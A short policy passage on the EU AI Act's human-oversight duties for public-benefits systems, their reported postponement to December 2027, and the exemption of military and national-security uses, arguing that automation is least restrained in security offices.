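The EU's AI Act adds duties, including human oversight, for systems that help to decide who receives public benefits. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties until December 2027, and Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR doesn't cover national security either. European law therefore restrains automation least in military and security offices, where foreign rivalry should create the most pressure to automate.
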